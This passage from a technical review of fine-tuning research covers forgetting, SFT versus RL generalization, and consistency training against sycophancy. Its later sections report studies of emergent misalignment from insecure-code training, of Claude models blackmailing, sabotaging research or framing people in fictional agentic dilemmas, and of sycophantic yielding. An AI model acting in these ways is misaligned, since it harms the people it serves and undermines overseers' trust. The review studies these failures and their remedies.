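LoRA's poor result here is doubtful. One of the three models, Gemma 3 4B, scored exactly 12.41% on the general tests at both learning rates, which suggests a fault in those runs. Without that model, LoRA at the higher rate averaged 66% on the general tests, compared with 44% for ordinary SFT, but it also learned much less, averaging 21% on the medical task against 56%. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so these models were probably undertrained. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that a 205-million-parameter model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. LoRA may reduce forgetting in some cases, but not reliably.

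At the higher rate, averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models recovered 26 points of general ability but lost 16 points of the medical skill. *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Hao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also found that combining an original model with its fine-tuned version preserved general knowledge.

**Reducing the weight of surprising targets** preserved more of the medical skill. TALR, Lin and colleagues' own method, multiplies each token's loss by a factor that shrinks as the model's probability for that token falls. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that forgetting fell greatly when the loss left out tokens for which the model was confident of something other than the target. A faulty rephrasing can produce such a target, because its copied answer contradicts a correct answer the model is sure of. Checking rephrasings may therefore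 protect general ability as well as accuracy on the task. Ignoring surprising targets has a drawback, because targets the model still needs to learn from are also surprising.

Stopping training early seems to help little. Joshi and colleagues found that severe forgetting began early in training, so fewer passes would not have prevented it. In the Qwen3-14B-Base experiment at the lower rate, the IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 40.5% after one pass and was 41.6% after two.

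**Mixing in general data** addresses the cause more directly, because it gives the loss a term for behaviour that should stay the same. Marek and colleagues write the combined loss as

L = L_new + λ L_replay

where L_replay covers text that represents the model's earlier training and λ sets its weight. The original training data is often unavailable, so they had the model generate text itself, starting from nothing but the marker that opens a document. For L_replay, they penalised any change in the model's output probabilities on this text. When they trained Llama 3.2 1B to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, this nearly eliminated the loss on three tests of science and general knowledge.

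The effect of general data depends on how it enters the loss. Marek and colleagues also tried text from another model's training set, which worked as well as the self-generated text when used with the penalty on changed probabilities. When used with the ordinary SFT loss, it made forgetting worse than using no general data, probably because the model then had to learn a second new kind of text. Adding more new tasks does not replace general data. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by 16.9 points, from 47.5% to 30.6%, when a model learned several tasks one after another, and it still fell by 14.3 points when the model learned them all together.

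Replay can also fail when a very small model has been trained on an enormous amount of text, because the model may have no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues found that such a model could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English.

Training on the model's own outputs can help when a low learning rate is not enough. Joshi and colleagues tested self-distillation, in which the model writes an answer and then learns from the token probabilities of a copy that has seen the correct answer. On the bar exam, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 points of general ability, better than ordinary SFT on both counts. On science questions, it gained 37.0 points and lost 3.2, while SFT gained 34.6 and lost 1.4, so neither was clearly better. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) takes a related approach, keeping the model close to a reference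 that moves gradually during training, and reports general scores near those of the original model.

### Fact editing

Researchers who study fact editing try to change a single fact that a model states, then measure transfer to new wordings and damage to other knowledge in the same experiment. They check whether the model gives the new answer to the training prompt and to rephrased versions of it, and whether its answers about other facts stay the same.

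*Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (Gangadhar and Stratos, 2024) showed that ordinary SFT can edit a model's facts well if the training data includes both paraphrases of the edit and facts that should stay unchanged. Suppose the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Training on paraphrases of that statement helps the change carry over to new wordings, but the model could also lower its loss by placing every Paris landmark in Rome. Gangadhar and Stratos therefore also trained on the unchanged facts, which is a form of replay. On two standard datasets, this method matched or outperformed specialised editing methods on a combined score.

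Combined scores in this field are usually harmonic means, which a single weak result lowers more than it would an ordinary average. A model that scored 100% on the edited prompts, 90% on the rephrased ones and 60% on unrelated facts would get 79% rather than 83%. But the unrelated facts in such tests are short statements much like the edited ones, so a good score on them does not show that the model can still write code or follow instructions.

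### What the robustness studies measured

Most of the evidence above comes from teaching models new skills. Stability training often requires less change to the model, because it can already do the task under some wordings. That should reduce forgetting, but few of the robustness studies measured it.

In the worst result, from Sun and colleagues, SFT on paraphrased instructions lowered Flan-T5-3B's MMLU score by 8 points. Their learning rate was 100 times the higher of the two that Lin and colleagues compared. T5 models usually tolerate higher rates, so the learning rate may explain only part of the loss. FLAN's smaller versions also got worse at unseen tasks. But models trained on damaged instructions mostly scored about the same on benchmarks as models trained on clean ones.

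Results for BCT were better. Accuracy on clean prompts changed only slightly when researchers trained models to resist suggested answers. Two of the remedies above may have helped, since the targets were the models' own answers and Chua and colleagues mixed in ordinary instructions.

However, BCT's targets differ from what the model would have written in response to the cued prompts. In the earlier example, training raised the probability of A on a cued prompt from 0.40 to 0.95. If B is the only alternative, the KL divergence on that prompt is 1.14, even though the model itself supplied the target. Training is meant to change the answers to cued prompts, so a large divergence on them is a poor sign of forgetting. Divergence on ordinary prompts would be more informative.

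Choi, Meng and colleagues, and the PAFT experiments all measured their stability gains only on the tasks the models were trained for, so their results would not show a loss of instruction following like the one in the nutrition models.

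## Tests on inputs unlike the training data

Training on rephrasings teaches a model to ignore certain differences between prompts. A model that has learned to skip the instruction will answer the question it was trained on even when the new wording means something different. Researchers have looked for such failures on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from the training data. Some changed the rules of the trained task, and others checked whether training on one kind of request changed how a model responded to unrelated ones.

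### A card game with new rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, ran the best-known test of changed rules. A model received four playing cards and had to combine their values into a formula equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. Changing the rule, unlike rephrasing the prompt, changes which answers are correct. For example, with a king, a six and two fours, 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 is correct under the training rule, but the test rule requires a different formula, such as 4 × (13 − 6) − 4.

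In their other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It chose among compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. Both tasks had a text version and a version with images.

The researchers gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then trained it further with either more SFT or reinforcement learning (RL), using equal amounts of computation. In RL, a program checked each answer and set the reward. The table gives scores on the changed tests as percentages. The score for navigation with new directions is the share of correct steps, and the other scores are success rates.

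| Test | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text, new card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images, new card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card game, images, new suit colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

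SFT lowered every score and RL raised every score. Chu and colleagues concluded that SFT tends to memorise its training data, while RL learns rules that carry over to unfamiliar inputs.

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% in text navigation is too large to suggest that the model only got worse at finding its way. A model that kept answering "north" would score close to zero even if it could identify the correct route. The percentages for new cities match a test of only 18 routes. If the test was that small, SFT completed just one fewer route, but RL completed 11 more.

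Without any initial SFT, every RL run on the text card game failed because the model gave rambling answers that the checking program could not reward. After too much SFT, RL could not restore performance under the new rule. The gain from RL depended on how many attempts the model had at each problem, with feedback between attempts. On the text card game with new values, the gain was 6.0 points with ten attempts and 0.5 points with one.

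### Whether the models read the rule

The rule was the same in every training prompt, so a model could ignore it, as the nutrition models could ignore the instruction about which language to reply in. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* tested whether this explains the failures. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Sokoban's training prompts called the moves Up, Down, Left and Right, and the test prompts gave them new names, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

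After SFT on bare answers, both models solved more than 90% of puzzles with the old names and none with the new ones. When the researchers kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones, Qwen succeeded 93% of the time and Llama 90%. The models had learned to solve the puzzle, but they did not follow the instruction about what to call the moves. Early in training, most of their answers had still followed the new instructions, so SFT had weakened an ability they already had.

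The explanation fits Qwen less well in the card game. When face cards were all worth 5 or all worth 7, Qwen got 23% to 25% of deals right, and almost none of its answers were right under the old rule.

The proposed remedy was to vary the rule during training. Each Sokoban example used four random words as the names of the moves, and the prompt stated which move each word meant. If each name is a single token, a model that ignores the stated meanings can do no better than give each name a probability of 1/4, for a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Using the stated meanings can bring the loss close to zero. With fixed names, a model could reach zero loss even if it ignored them.

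The researchers also tried targets with worked reasoning instead of bare answers. These are the percentage success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, with Sokoban's three sets of new names averaged:

| Training | Sokoban, old names | Sokoban, new names | Cards, old values | Cards, J = Q = K = 5 | Cards, J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only, one rule | 98 | 0 | 61 | 23 | 6 |
| SFT, answers only, varied rules | 91 | 88 | 78 | 71 | 7 |
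| SFT, reasoning, one rule | 100 | 58 | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| SFT, reasoning, varied rules | 100 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 89 |
| RL, one rule | 90 | 67 | 93 | 80 | 80 |

Varying the rule nearly solved the problem of new names in Sokoban, but it barely helped with the change in the last column, which is the one Chu and colleagues tested. The varied training rules never gave a card a value above 10, so a model could read the new rule correctly and still be unable to calculate with 13. Training on worked reasoning raised scores substantially there, even with a single rule. Llama showed the same pattern, scoring 6% after training on varied rules with bare answers and 86% after training on one rule with worked reasoning.

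The comparison with RL has three weaknesses. The worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained on each task with RL, so SFT was partly imitating behavior learned through RL. The researchers also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, which hides any decline later in training. Llama's RL run reached only 43% on Sokoban with the old names, so it was a weak baseline.

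This kind of variety differs from adding rephrasings. The loss favors ignoring differences between prompts that share a target, but responding to those that change the target. A training set can include both kinds of variety, as FLAN's did.

### Accuracy that peaks early

Comparing only the start and end of training can also mislead. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), accuracy on the card game with new values rose early in SFT and then fell, while accuracy under the training rule kept improving. Llama-3.2-11B peaked at 17.5%, fell to 9.0% by the end of SFT and recovered to 15.4% after RL. Qwen2.5-7B scored 19.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% at the same points. These percentages are consistent with a test of 234 deals. If the test was that size, Qwen got only six fewer deals right after its peak, which could easily be chance, while Llama got 20 fewer.

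Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, followed the same decline more closely. This study is not an independent replication, because it shares a lead author, two models and the card game with the earlier one. It does add navigation and a set of mathematics problems. In the card game, Llama had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50, and its accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100. The usual check for overfitting would not have revealed the decline, because the loss on unseen examples under the training rule was still falling.

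The researchers also started RL from many SFT checkpoints. RL improved accuracy under the new rule only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, and it rarely exceeded the best score SFT reached earlier. At those checkpoints, the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of problems under the training rule. RL learns from the contrast between better and worse attempts, so it learns little when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

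The claim that RL only restores what SFT had lost is harder to establish, because the comparison uses the highest of many SFT scores. If 16 checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 15% on a test of 234 deals, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 19% on average. A team that wants to stop training at the peak should therefore use one out-of-distribution test to choose the checkpoint and another to measure its accuracy.

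Jin and colleagues also looked for the change inside the models. They split each weight matrix W into UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds strengths and U and V hold directions. Restoring the directions from an earlier checkpoint changed accuracy much more than restoring the strengths, which had almost no effect. But the strengths had barely changed during training, so restoring them could hardly have mattered. The experiment shows where the change was but not what caused it.

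A similar decline appeared outside these games. After SFT on mathematical reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.1% over six other benchmarks, compared with 55.3% at its best checkpoint. RL raised the average to 54.6%, but instruction following barely recovered. The IFEval score fell from 61.4% to 52.1% during SFT and was 52.3% after RL. Most of the recovery in the average came from gains of about 5.7 points each in truthfulness and on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. The model ended up clearly better than at its earlier peak only on the two knowledge and reasoning tests.

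An early peak is consistent with the finding of Joshi and colleagues that stopping early would not have prevented severe forgetting, because they measured abilities the model had before training. Those abilities can only decline or hold steady if training teaches nothing relevant, while skill at a new card game has to improve before it can decline.

### The evidence from 2026

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports the opposite trend. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems with long worked solutions. Scores on several other kinds of task fell after one pass, but after eight passes they were higher than before training. Science questions rose from 44.1% to 63.3%, coding from 37.5% to 55.1% and IFEval from 64.2% to 68.9%. If training had stopped after one pass, SFT would have appeared to damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

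The recovery depended on the data and the model. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems left IFEval at 52.8% and coding at 20.4%. When trained on the same good data, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained little or got worse on every test. The reasoning in the targets mattered more than the content of the problems. Training on Countdown, a number game similar to the 24-point card game, raised the 14B model's science score to 53.0% but slightly lowered its IFEval score.

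It is unclear why Qwen2.5-7B got worse at following instructions in one study while Qwen3-14B got better in the other. The studies used different data and models, and the final checkpoint Jin and colleagues chose may have fallen within a temporary dip. It is not safe to assume an early peak or a late recovery without testing several checkpoints.

RL generates many answers to each question, while SFT often uses just one, so Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked whether earlier comparisons had given SFT enough data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct answer per question did worse. SFT matched RL when trained on about 138,000 answers, the number that RL had generated, even though about 98,000 of them were wrong. It outperformed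 RL when 90% of the answers came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model.

That result shows that SFT can transfer well, but not that it can replace RL, because most of the best training data came from a model already trained with RL. The scores also partly measure answer format. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, the original model scored 9.2% and one SFT model scored 1.1%, while guessing would give about 10%. Fine-tuned versions of the same model scored over 65% in Jin and colleagues' experiments, so the low scores must come largely from answers that the scoring program could not read. MMLU-Pro and one other test with a very low starting score account for more than half of RL's ten-point gain.

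Hou and colleagues also prove a result about a simplified one-layer model, which suggests why more answers help. In this model, each question has K correct methods, and SFT learns them in proportion to how often they appear in the data. SFT almost always succeeds on a new problem if the method it needs makes up at least 1/log K of the training answers (about 22% for K = 100), but succeeds at most half the time if the share is at most 1/K (1%). RL rewards every correct method equally, so it learns them all. Adding rephrased prompts that share one target would not help with this, because it adds no new methods.

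Other results from the same year also suggest that generalization depends on the SFT data. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared SFT on varied worked solutions with SFT on similar ones, each followed by the same RL. On kinds of task that were absent from SFT but included in RL, OLMo3-7B solved 16.9 percentage points more problems after training on the varied solutions, with eight attempts per problem. For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap in generalization between SFT and RL.

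The measurements by Chu and colleagues still stand, and later experiments reproduced the main pattern. But Chu and colleagues' general conclusion that SFT memorises does not hold. SFT on bare answers under one fixed rule can teach a model to ignore the rule, but training on varied rules and worked reasoning largely prevents this. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly suggests that poor generalisation may result from unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit of SFT. There is less evidence about the image tests, which changed the suit colours or the cities but not the rules. A habit of ignoring the rule therefore cannot explain why SFT lowered those scores. Most of the 2026 studies also changed the subject of the questions rather than the rules, so they provide little evidence about whether a model will notice a changed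 instruction.

### One output, two lessons

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on requests unrelated to the training task. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding answers that contained security flaws. The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also behaved in toxic and otherwise harmful ways on general prompts. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

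The effect did not occur when the training prompts presented the insecure code as educational. This control used the same outputs and changed only the wording of the requests, so what a model learns from a target output depends on the prompt paired with it.

The toy model from the first section shows how this could happen. Its score now determines the probability of writing insecure code. One weight, at −3, applies to every prompt and represents a general tendency to do harm. Another, at 5, applies only when the user has asked for insecure code. The probability is 0.05 for an ordinary request and 0.88 when someone teaching a security class asks for insecure code. Training on insecure code after the ordinary request raises the general weight by 0.95, because the model had given that code a low probability. Training on the same code after the teacher's request raises it by 0.12. The probability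 of insecure code on other ordinary requests rises to 0.11 in the first case and stays at 0.05 in the second.

This explains why the prompt matters, but it assumes without explanation that one weight governs many kinds of harmful behaviour. It is harder to explain why training a real model on code would affect such different behaviour.

The control matters for anyone who rewrites training prompts. Suppose a program shortens "Show my security class a login form with an injection flaw" to "Write a login form" and keeps the original flawed code as the target. The new prompt gives no reason for the flaw, so the example teaches the model to harm an unsuspecting user. The usual checks are whether a rephrasing keeps the meaning and the correct answer, but they should also cover whether it keeps any context that makes the answer appropriate.

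Fine-tuning on harmless data can still weaken safety training. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, three models became more likely to comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning on long worked solutions to mathematics problems.

### Training on advice about dilemmas

Good conduct can also carry over to different situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, a model working as an agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in these ways, averaged over the three tests.

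| Further training | Size of the data | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the first set of similar dilemmas had surprisingly little effect, although the model behaved well in every example. To get better answers, the researchers had Claude respond to prompts with added instructions, then removed the instructions before training. The new answers included more reasoning about ethics and values. As in BCT, the model learned to respond to one prompt as it had responded to another, in this case to the prompt without the instructions as it had to the prompt with them.

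In the advice data, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for help, and the model gives advice but takes no action. Training on this data worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas resembling the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much data. It also did better on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misconduct. Training directly on dilemmas resembling the test improved the test scores without a corresponding improvement on held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such direct training risky because it removes a warning sign and may leave the underlying problem in place.

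The advice data's effectiveness depended on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, rather than on the distance between the training prompts and the test. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, barely better than with no training, compared with 2% when they instead left out a step that improved the prompts. The advice set and the sets of similar dilemmas therefore differed in both subject and how their answers were produced, and the experiment does not fully separate the effects of these two differences.

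Other details of the prompt still affected behavior. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, though the name should have been irrelevant. In separate RL experiments, the researchers added descriptions of software tools to chat prompts and varied the system prompts, but left the users' requests unchanged. The requests didn't call for the tools, yet this training substantially reduced misconduct in the dilemmas. Earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so the additions probably helped the model apply that training when working as an agent.

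In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report transfer across a wider set of problems. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in long conversations designed to expose misconduct, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods were the best of many attempts, so a typical method may not transfer as well.

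Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment about the company's experience, not an experimental result. It is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, whose own first attempt transferred badly. They arrived at the advice data after trying many versions on the same few tests, so the result on the separate audit is better evidence of general improvement than the 1% rate in the dilemmas.

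## Controlled tests of what consistency-trained models ignore and reinforce

Irpan and colleagues tested BCT only with wrong suggestions. Two studies from 2026 examine cases where the user's suggestion is right and cases where the model's own answer, which consistency training uses as a target, is wrong.

### Right and wrong suggestions

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. The suggestion was right for 239 of the questions. The models replied with a letter and no reasoning.

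The researchers compared four methods on the same prompts: BCT, ACT, attention consistency training (AttCT) and rate-matching consistency training (RMCT). AttCT matches how strongly the model attends to each part of the question with and without the cue. RMCT uses reinforcement learning to make the model pick the suggested option equally often with and without the cue.

They used two measures. Harmful-cue following is how often a wrong suggestion makes a model give the suggested answer, among questions it gets right without a cue. Helpful-cue following is how often a right suggestion makes it answer correctly, among questions it gets wrong without a cue. They would call a method selective if harmful-cue following fell by at least 5 percentage points and helpful-cue following fell by no more than half as much.

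Every method made the models follow wrong suggestions (harmful cues) less often on new questions. The rate fell from 49% to between 9% and 26% on Gemma, and from 56% to between 4% and 35% on Llama. But in a larger test that also varied the position of the suggestion, all four methods reduced helpful-cue following even more than harmful-cue following on both models.

The two measures use different questions, and a model may be easier to sway on questions it would get wrong anyway. Gupta and colleagues therefore also gave right and wrong suggestions for the same questions, all of which the model answered wrongly without a cue both before and after training. The table shows how often it gave the suggested answer:

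| Method | Gemma, right suggestion | Gemma, wrong suggestion | Llama, right suggestion | Llama, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Training reduced the influence of right suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. The original models had followed right suggestions only 2 to 10 points more often than wrong ones, so they had little ability to recognise a correct answer when a user suggested it, and training did not improve that ability.

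### Why the loss rewards ignoring every cue

In BCT, the target is the model's answer to the clean prompt, so it does not depend on the cue. Suppose that without a cue, a model gives options A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The user suggests B, which is correct. A model that ignores the suggestion keeps its original probabilities, and its expected loss is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.1) = 1.17

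A model that follows the suggestion might give B a probability of 0.8, A 0.1, and C and D 0.05 each. Its expected loss is

−(0.5 ln 0.1 + 0.3 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.05) = 1.82

The second model is much more likely to be right, but its loss is higher. The expected loss is lowest when the cued probabilities equal the clean ones, whichever option the user suggests. The other three methods also compare cued with clean behaviour, so ignoring the cue is the best solution for them too.

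Of the 239 training questions with a correct suggestion, the BCT target contradicted the suggestion on 144 for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

The users' suggestions in the data were also right only 20% of the time, less often than a random choice among four options, which would be right 25% of the time. Learning to ignore them was therefore sensible on that data, but it becomes a disadvantage when real users are right more often than chance.

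### Moving the cue

In training, the suggestion always came before the question. Gupta and colleagues tested six wordings of the suggestion in four positions, using 400 new questions. The table shows the share of harmful-cue following that each method removed. A negative figure means the model followed wrong suggestions more often than before.

| Method and model | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
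|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT, Gemma | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| ACT, Gemma | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| AttCT, Gemma | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| RMCT, Gemma | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| BCT, Llama | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| ACT, Llama | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| AttCT, Llama | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| RMCT, Llama | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

Later suggestions had more influence before training, but this does not explain why training reduced their influence less. The original Gemma followed 49% of wrong suggestions placed before the question and 88% of those placed at the end. Among suggestions of similar initial strength, ACT on Llama still removed 82% of harmful-cue following when the suggestion came before the options and 17% when it came after them.

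RMCT held up best on Llama. Its good results on Gemma came partly from the model's tendency to answer D, which it did on 54% of clean test questions. A model that always answers D seems to resist every suggestion of A, B or C. Under a stricter count that corrects for this, RMCT removed only 18% just after the options and 10% at the end, no more than BCT.

Rewording the suggestion mattered much less than moving it. When the suggestion came before the options, most methods reduced the influence of the three wordings that never occurred in training about as much as that of the three used in training.

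The suggestion's position likely matters in part because these models process text from left to right, so each token's internal state depends only on earlier text. When the suggestion comes first, it can affect how the model represents the question and the options, and training can weaken its influence there. When it comes after the options, the model has already processed them, so training can weaken its influence only on the few tokens that follow.

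### Changing the BCT data

Gupta and colleagues tried several changes to BCT. The results below are for Gemma, with falls in percentage points averaged over all four positions.

| Version of BCT | Fall in harmful-cue following | Fall in helpful-cue following | Harmful-cue following removed at end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.4 | 38.4 | 18% |
| Suggestions in all four positions | 53.4 | 66.8 | 93% |
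| Loss on the answer only | 56.5 | 65.2 | 85% |
| Targets that trust suggestions 80% | 19.1 | 27.6 | 8% |
| Targets that use the correct answer | 22.9 | 24.3 | 4% |
| Control without suggestions | 16.2 | 16.9 | – |

Training with suggestions in every position largely solved the position problem on Gemma. On Llama, it also helped with suggestions at the end of the prompt, but the reduction for suggestions before the question fell from 72% to 38%.

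The standard version of BCT computed the loss on the prompt as well as the answer. The answer was a single letter, so most of the loss came from the question text, which may have weakened BCT in the comparison. Computing the loss on the answer only, as Irpan and colleagues did, gave a much stronger effect but was just as unselective. That version also used a learning rate ten times higher and no general instruction data, so the loss was not the only difference.

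Two versions used targets that took the suggestion into account. One treated every suggestion as if it had an 80% chance of being right, which, with four options, multiplies the suggested option's odds by 12. In the earlier example, the target would be B 84% of the time if the user correctly suggested B, and D 57% of the time if the user wrongly suggested D. This rule can teach a model to resist suggestions when it is already confident, but on other questions it trains the model to follow suggestions even when they are wrong.

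The other version used the correct answers. It kept the model's own answer when that was right, corrected a wrong answer when the suggestion was right, and dropped the remaining questions. In the remaining data, the suggestion was always right when the model's own answer was wrong, so the model could have learned to trust suggestions when unsure. But only about a fifth of the remaining examples taught this, and the model did not become selective about which suggestions it followed. On Llama, neither version clearly reduced harmful-cue following.

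The control used the same targets and instruction data as standard BCT but left out the suggestions. On Gemma, it reduced the model's tendency to follow suggestions like those in training by about two-thirds as much as BCT did, so much of BCT's effect there came from training the model on its own answers. On Llama, the control made the model follow suggestions more.

### The attention heads that carry the cue

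An attention head is a component that moves information from one part of a prompt to another. In earlier work, Gupta and colleagues had identified a few heads that read the suggested letter and carry its influence to the answer. They then tested whether consistency training had stopped the models from using those heads.

They took the questions that a model answered correctly without a cue but still got wrong when a user suggested a wrong answer. They reran each cued prompt, replacing the output of these heads at the answer position with their output from the prompt without the cue. If the errors no longer depended on these heads, the replacement would make little difference.

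On Gemma, it corrected 82% of the original model's errors and 84% to 91% of the trained models' errors. On Llama, it corrected 65% and 60% to 81%, respectively. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Most of these errors came from types of cue not used in training.

The test covers only the errors that remained, so it does not show how training fixed the others. The researchers therefore copied the trained model's attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either block before the heads reproduced about half to three-quarters of the improvement, while copying the layers after them reproduced at most 8%. These methods seem to work mainly by weakening the signal before it reaches the heads. That would explain why right and wrong suggestions both lose influence, since both use the same route.

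If the heads still work, later training might bring cue following back. After 125 steps of ordinary instruction training, all the consistency-trained models followed suggestions more often, but so did the original models. After subtracting that general rise, the researchers found no clear evidence that the effect of consistency training had worn off.

### Models that stop accepting valid corrections

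A model that ignores a correct suggestion loses accuracy, but it isn't necessarily ignoring evidence, because a suggestion is only a hint. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether training models to resist pressure also makes them ignore evidence. They measured how often a user's unsupported objection led a model to abandon a right answer, and how often a reference note led it to correct a wrong one.

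They used DPO to train four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. One set of training examples rewarded keeping a right answer under pressure, and another rewarded accepting good evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. Training should lower yielding (giving up a right answer under pressure) and raise updating (accepting good evidence).

| Test | Yielding, pressure examples only | Updating, pressure examples only | Yielding, both sets | Updating, both sets |
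|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (checking claims) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training only against pressure severely damaged the model's use of evidence on EX-FEVER but improved it on PopQA, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Adding examples of good evidence repaired the loss on EX-FEVER, but on AQuA the combined training made the model yield more to pressure. Results for the other models were also mixed, and training Qwen3 8B against pressure made it yield more on all four tests. Ma and colleagues report that SFT on the preferred answers produces the same trade-off as DPO.

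They also found that many of the same internal components drove both behaviours. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found a similar link across released models: the less sycophantic ones were also less willing to revise their answers given other information. Its remedies were prompts and changes to internal states during use, so it does not show the effects of fine-tuning.

The effect also appears in larger models that reason before answering. According to Gupta and colleagues, Tang and Khanna (2026) trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models with targets equivalent to BCT's, and the models agreed less with users who suggested the correct answer. Rewarding correct answers instead may avoid this. Wang and colleagues (2026) did so using reinforcement learning with suggestions that were right half the time, and their models kept their performance when the suggestion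 was right.

### Matching rates instead of whole answers

BCT targets are written from prompts without the cue, so they never mention it. Training on them can therefore teach a model to stop mentioning a cue, even on questions where the cue still affects its answer. To avoid this, Imran and colleagues developed RMCT, which rewards only the model's choice of answer, not its reasoning.

For each question, the model writes many responses to the cued prompt and many to the clean one. Let p be the share of cued responses that pick the suggested option and p₀ the share of clean responses that do. Each cued response gets the reward

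r = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the response picks the suggested option and 0 if it does not. If p is 0.40 and p₀ is 0.05, a response that follows the suggestion gets −0.21 and one that does not gets +0.14. When the two rates match, every reward is zero.

When Imran and colleagues trained models to resist misleading arguments, BCT reduced the effect of those arguments more than RMCT did. On five other cues that were not used in training, the two methods did about equally well on Llama 3.1 8B, but only RMCT helped on GPT-OSS 20B.

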